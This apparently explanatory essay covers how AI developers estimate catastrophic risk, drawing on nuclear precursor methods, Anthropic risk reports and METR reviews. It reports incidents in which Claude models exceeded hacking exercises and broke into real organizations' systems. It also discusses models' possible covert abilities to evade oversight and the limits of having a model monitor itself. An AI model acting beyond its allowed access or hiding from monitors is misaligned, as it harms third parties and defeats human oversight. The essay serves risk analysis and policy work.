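Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research in any field. METR (2026) replied in May that the argument left out a class of scenarios in which AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can do all of the work. METR also criticized a staff survey for its small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR considered the evidence in the report inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because later tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported it.

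By August, Anthropic was comparing the speed-up with an early warning threshold of a doubling in the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

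The public wording was compatible with the private estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. A reader deciding whether stricter safeguards were due would have needed both the estimate and its uncertainty.

METR's estimate for October illustrates that an uncertainty interval may cover little of the actual uncertainty. Its main analysis found that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

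Outside reviewers can also miss things. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers with only a report can test its reasoning, but they have trouble discovering facts it omits. For the October estimate, METR had much more access, including internal data and interviews with researchers. However, METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

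METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring on the assumption, which the public can't check, that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### Frequency limits for screening

Nuclear analysts can drop a scenario when its frequency is below an agreed limit. To do the same for AI, a regulator would have to define the harm, choose a unit such as a year of one model's operation, and set the limit. Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide what level of risk is acceptable. They describe one possible system in which regulators compare each developer's results with limits set in advance.

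A limit is useful only if someone can show that a scenario is below it. Suppose a developer models its risk of catastrophe as 1 percent per year and uses the NRC's rule for dropping any sequence that contributes less than 1 percent of the total. The limit for one scenario is then 1 in 10,000 per year. By the rule for software tests, showing from experience that a scenario is below this limit would take about 30,000 years of operation without such a catastrophe.

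Developers would therefore have to use bounding arguments, such as one based on the bank's limit on what a payment agent can spend. If a scenario has no such limit, they should keep a rough estimate for it in the total.

### Near misses and incident reports

A precursor program needs a steady supply of reports about events in which some safeguards failed and others held. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 now require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, but mainly those that have already caused serious harm. A similar rule for nuclear plants would have missed nearly every precursor in the NRC's program.

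Some developers disclose their own near misses. Suppose one reports that a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't meant to have, but did no harm. An analyst would treat the event as a precursor and ask what else would have had to fail for anyone to be seriously harmed.

The analyst might assume that a model in this position takes a harmful action 20 percent of the time, that monitoring fails to stop it in 10 percent of those cases, and that 1 in 1,000 of the unstopped actions leads to a catastrophe:

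0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00002

That score, 2 in 100,000, would make the event a precursor by the NRC's standard. However, the same ability that got the model online may help it avoid the monitor. If monitoring fails half the time in such cases, the score would be five times as high. The NRC can take most of its figures from equipment records, but nearly every figure here would be a guess.

Anthropic's disclosures give some real data for the first figure. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

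Four other incidents happened in exercises built by a single outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of these incidents by searching transcripts of its models' activity. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and that set was discovered while staff were gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched far more widely and found no other incidents as serious.

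| Where the incidents came from | Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's exercise, internet access deliberately on | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of exercises where it thought Claude could have got online | 3 | About 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | About 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The units differ, and one incident may involve several transcripts. The rates differ by a factor of millions mainly because of what the searches counted. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which a model had both an opportunity to break in and a task that might lead it to try, and nobody has published that number. An AI reporting system should therefore record, for each incident, the number of comparable runs, which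 safeguards failed, and which worked.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the causes as poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described the last two in documents about earlier models. As with many nuclear precursors, known weaknesses combined in an unexpected way.

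Collections based on news reports are a poor substitute because a count of their entries can include publicity as well as incidents. For example, one entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a news article about the August risk report.

### Multipliers, knowledge ratings and separate safeguards

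To use a multiplier like NASA's margin ratio, analysts need comparable past systems with numerical risk estimates and a record of their later outcomes. AI has almost no such history. The higher ratios, which would seem to suit a developer working quickly on an unfamiliar design, come from a few launch vehicles, and there is little reason to expect the same numbers for AI. When the modeled risk is large, the ratios can also produce probabilities above 100 percent. With a ratio of 9, a modeled risk of 15 percent would become 150 percent.

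Developers could start building a record now by forecasting how many incidents of each listed type will occur in the next six months, then counting those incidents and any of unlisted types. After doing this for several models, they would have a multiplier for adjusting their estimates of common harms, though it would be of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophes.

Knowledge ratings need criteria that different reviewers apply in the same way. Almost any estimate of an AI catastrophe would rest on weak knowledge by Flage and Aven's criteria, because there are no catastrophes to learn from and experts disagree. Rating the knowledge behind each step separately would be more useful. Reviewers might have strong knowledge of whether a model can write a certain attack but weak knowledge of whether criminals would use it. METR already separated the level of risk from the strength of the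 evidence informally in its May review, when it accepted a conclusion of very low risk but rejected the evidence for it.

Defense in depth works only if the safeguards don't share a weakness, and much of Anthropic's case on misalignment depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to get around the company's oversight unnoticed. If that claim is wrong, clean test results, monitoring logs that show no problems, and good experience with earlier models all become less reassuring. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the section's limitations.

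Using Claude to check Claude creates a similar dependence. In the wider search for incidents, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic also had it review the risk assessment. No human team could read that many transcripts, so using Claude to search them is reasonable. But a developer also needs protection that would work even if the model were hiding something, such as a network with no outside connection. The four misconfigured exercises lacked that protection, and their cyber safeguards were deliberately off.

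### A worked statement

Here is how a fictional developer might state a risk estimate that allows for omissions:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event | An incident that could not have happened without our model and that kills at least 50 people or does $1 billion in damage |
| System and period | The current model with its current tools and safeguards, for one year |
| Modeled risk | 1 percent: cyberattacks 0.6, biological attacks 0.3, actions by the model against our instructions 0.1 |
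| Known omissions | Theft of the model; interactions with other companies' agents |
| Risk coverage, C | Between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Total risk | Between 1.25 and 5 percent |
| Outside the total | Job losses; harm that builds up over several years |
| Strength of knowledge | Moderate for the model's abilities; weak for attackers' behavior and for C |
| Triggers for revision | A more capable model or new tools; an incident of an unlisted type; a safeguard found not to be working; six months since the last review |

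The total risk is the modeled risk divided by C, the share of the total that the modeled scenarios account for. C ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so the total is between 1.25 and 5 times the modeled risk. The statement of the estimate separates known omissions, which the total has to allow for, from harms outside the estimate's scope.

Each end of the range for C needs a reason. For example, if reviewers roughly estimate that the two known omissions add at least 0.25 percentage points, the total is at least 1.25 percent and C is at most 0.8.

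To find a lower limit for C, suppose that comparable models have operated for a combined 60 years without such an incident. By the same rule as for software tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below about 3 ÷ 60, or 5 percent, so C is at least 0.2. This limit may not hold for the new model, because most of those models were less capable.

The statement should not stay in force indefinitely. Anthropic's August report came out about a month after its July 15 coverage date, when the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK exercise. An eleven-month gap in a safeguard would meet the third trigger on the day somebody found it, and the developer would have to correct both its current and earlier statements.

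If a new safeguard halves the modeled risk to 0.5 percent and the developer leaves C unchanged, the estimated total falls to between 0.625 and 2.5 percent. Leaving C unchanged assumes that the safeguard also halves the risk from theft, other companies' agents and scenarios nobody has thought of. If it doesn't reduce those risks, they still contribute 0.25 to 4 percentage points, and the total is between 0.75 and 4.5 percent. The developer should use the second range unless it can explain why the safeguard would also work against unlisted scenarios.

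### Whether to publish a coverage figure

Critics can fairly object that 0.2 and 0.8 are largely judgments. Dividing by them turns a guess into a percentage, and readers may then treat 5 percent as the worst possible case. A developer that wants approval could also choose a high C to lower the estimate. These objections are strongest against a single value, such as "C is 0.5, so the risk is 2 percent," which wrongly suggests that someone has measured C.

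A developer that publishes only the 1 percent is still making a judgment. A regulator who compares 1 percent with a limit on total risk is treating C as 1, the one value that the known omissions rule out. A warning that the estimate may be incomplete is more honest, but the regulator still has to decide how much weight to give it.

The range is most useful for checking whether C affects the decision. The fictional model passes at both ends of the range if the limit is 6 percent and fails at both if the limit is 1 percent. If the limit is 2 percent, the model passes only if C is at least 0.5, so reviewers should ask whether anyone has good evidence that the listed scenarios carry at least half the risk. Nobody does in this example, so the developer should reduce the risk or learn more before claiming to meet the limit.

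A developer with no evidence for either end of a range shouldn't invent one. It can state that the risk is "at least 1 percent, if our figures for the listed scenarios are right", name the exclusions, and calculate the lowest C at which the model would still meet the limit. That calculation needs only the modeled risk and the limit.
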